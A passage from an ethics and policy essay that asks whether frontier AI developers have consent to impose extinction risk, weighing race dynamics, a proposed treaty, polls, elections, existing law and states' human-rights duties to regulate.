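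None of the estimates in the first table measures how much a single company adds to the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12% if Anthropic closes down and leaves the field to less careful rivals, and 10% if it carries on. Carrying on would then prevent 160 million expected deaths, and the people at risk would have reason to welcome it. But suppose Anthropic's presence makes other developers hurry, so that the risk is 14% if it carries on. Carrying on would then cause 160 million expected deaths. Nobody can measure the difference reliably, and the company has a large financial interest in the answer.

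The record gives some reason for doubt. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. Each new company was meant to be a better alternative, but the result is a race between four companies.

The argument also can't turn doing harm into allowing it. The SS officer Franz still tortured his prisoner to death, even though Hans would have done it in his absence. At most, a company can claim that it does harm to prevent something worse that it can't prevent in any other way. A company that sincerely believed this would want a rule that bound all its rivals too, and it would guard its work closely. Christiano told Patel that the companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets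 from theft, since otherwise China could take them. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants them to stop that work now. If he is right about their security, a company that races to beat a reckless rival may end up supplying that rival with its models and research.

Some developers go further and treat the outcome as settled. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei, who runs one of the handful of companies that train frontier models, called humanity's encounter with powerful AI a "rite of passage" and "inevitable". If it were inevitable, asking for consent would be pointless, but it depends partly on what those companies choose to do.

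A treaty would remove developers' excuse that their rivals won't stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one, and acknowledges that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. These burdens would also fall on people who hadn't individually agreed to them. But if the governments that sign the treaty answer to voters, they have a better claim to impose these burdens than a company has to impose a risk of extinction.

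### Polls, elections and laws

Häggström wants collective consent, which a group gives through a procedure that binds all its members, so not everyone has to agree. He cites a 2008 article by Varelius on whether informed consent can work this way. In *Full speed ahead!* he calls for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority vote would still leave many people exposed to the risk against their will. If 60% of the world's eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would not have. A defender of rights might therefore also require, as Hansson does, that the benefits reach everyone at risk. Majority rule can still be defended because somebody has to decide, and a decision in which everyone has a say is fairer than one made by a single objector or company. A vote would also give people more say than bystanders to pathogen research have, since most of them don't hear about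 the experiments until they are over.

No developer can point to such a majority, and the available evidence suggests that one would be hard to find. Häggström cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs of a silent majority, at least in the West, for slowing the race to superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing it until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement that it is safe. The signatures show that many people object, but because the signatories chose themselves, we can't use them to estimate what share of the public does.

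People can refuse a risk without making its prevention society's top priority. Developers therefore can't show consent by pointing to Coleman and colleagues' research, in which the median American required a 30% chance of extinction before putting prevention first. Someone who puts healthcare first hasn't agreed to a 29% chance of extinction.

Polls are more useful for showing that consent is missing than for obtaining it. A company can hardly claim that people agreed if most of them say no. Even if most say yes, they have only given a pollster their opinion, probably without knowing much about the risk, and haven't authorised anyone to do anything.

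Elections confer authority, but Häggström thinks consent would require elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, and he wrote in 2025 that there had been none. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, elected a new Congress in November 2026, two months after Coxon's resignation had brought the extinction debate to a mass audience. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. But people voting for a member of Congress are also choosing between programmes on taxes, healthcare and everything else. Axios noted in September that Americans had turned against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before they heard about extinction, so even those who voted against AI might have been objecting to data centres rather than to the risk of extinction.

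Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. Even if all of them had voted to accept the risk, they would have had no more right to accept it for people in India or Nigeria than OpenAI has to accept it for Americans.

A developer might answer that its work is legal and that elected governments could have banned it. Most dangerous industries operate this way. People who live near a nuclear power station did not individually agree to it, but a government they can vote out has licensed it and set limits on the risk. The comparison works only if governments have considered the risk from AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, found that existing rules dealt with matters such as privacy, fraud and consumer safety, but not extinction. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" but does not directly address extinction.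 California's legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic harm from frontier models, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. He was an elected official, but he could not consent to the risk for people outside California.

Courts can't supply the missing consent either. In November 2026, nonprofits sued five developers for an injunction that would stop some of the work. If the nonprofits lose, the ruling won't mean that the people exposed to the risk have consented to it.

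### Whether states have a duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments aren't free to leave the matter alone. Their argument has three main steps:

1. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. This is a general principle of international law, and not just a rule about the environment.
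3. Human rights law requires states to take active steps to protect life. Read together with the precautionary principle, it requires them to regulate AI even though nobody knows the probability of extinction.

The second step is the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. A government that doesn't want to regulate can also deny that the principle has any legal force outside environmental treaties. The principle also needs some threshold for which dangers count, or it would have obliged governments to stop the Large Hadron Collider. AI meets any sensible threshold more easily than the collider would, because many of the people who know AI best think the danger is substantial.

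The third step has better support in case law, at least in Europe, where *Öneryıldız* and *Budayeva* were both decided under the right to life. AI development is a human activity, like the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız*, so governments should get less leeway over it than over natural hazards such as the mudslide in *Budayeva* or an asteroid.

A space agency may have no legal duty to protect people on another continent from an asteroid, but an AI that killed everyone would kill the citizens of every state, so each government would have failed its own people. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety in place before it is too late (Fortune, 2026).

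A government's duty to protect its citizens' lives would not depend on whether anyone had consented to the risk. A government could not meet that duty by accepting a 10% chance of death on its citizens' behalf. But few governments have a frontier AI developer to regulate. For most of the others, the duty could mean little more than pressing the United States and China to agree to limits.
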